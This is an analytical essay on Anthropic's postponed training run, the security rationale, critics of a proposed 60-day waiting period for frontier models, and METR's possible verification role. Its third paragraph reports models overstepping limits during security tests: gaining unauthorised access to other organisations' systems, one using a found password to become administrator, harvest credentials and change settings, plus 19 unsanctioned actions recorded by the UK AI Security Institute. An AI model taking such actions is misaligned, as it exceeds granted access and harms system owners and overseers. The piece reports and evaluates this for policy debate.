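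Anthropic said in its prospectus, before investors bought shares, that it had postponed the run by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. This makes it less likely that the company invented a safety reason after the sale, but it does not show that the computers, data and code were ready in November. A company whose training run was late for ordinary reasons would have reason to use the extra weeks for security and mention only that. METR could settle the matter by confirming from internal schedules that the run could have started on time.

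Critics also thought six weeks was too short to matter. Amodei called it "very substantial in a race" in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that the delay is a substantial competitive disadvantage, but it can still achieve little. Six weeks is enough to repair known security flaws and move sensitive work to protected computers. Researchers are much less likely to find, in that time, a reliable way to tell whether a model has hidden aims, which they have sought for years.

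Anthropic said that no incident caused the delay, although its prospectus disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more passwords and changed settings. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Acting before an accident is better than waiting for one, but Anthropic has not tied its delay to any event or measurement, so nobody can predict when it would delay a run again.

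The condition for restarting is just as hard to check. Anthropic has said only that it must be satisfied with its progress, whereas in September OpenAI at least named a gap it had to close. Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish a list of its security weaknesses, since the list would help thieves, but it could give METR the list in December and let METR announce in January whether the company had fixed everything on it.

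Other critics objected more to the law than to the delay. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could stop it. He also expected the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. Another critic thought Anthropic wanted rivals to wait while it caught up.

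A waiting period is less open to these abuses than most regulation. Officials need little discretion to enforce a fixed 60-day wait, and start-ups far from the frontier would not have to wait. The developer that automates its research fastest would also lose the most from waiting, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of the faster ones. Le Pogam's point applies more strongly to the agency's power to extend the wait, which could turn two months into an indefinite ban on using a model for research. Congress could limit that power by setting a maximum extension and letting developers appeal to a court.
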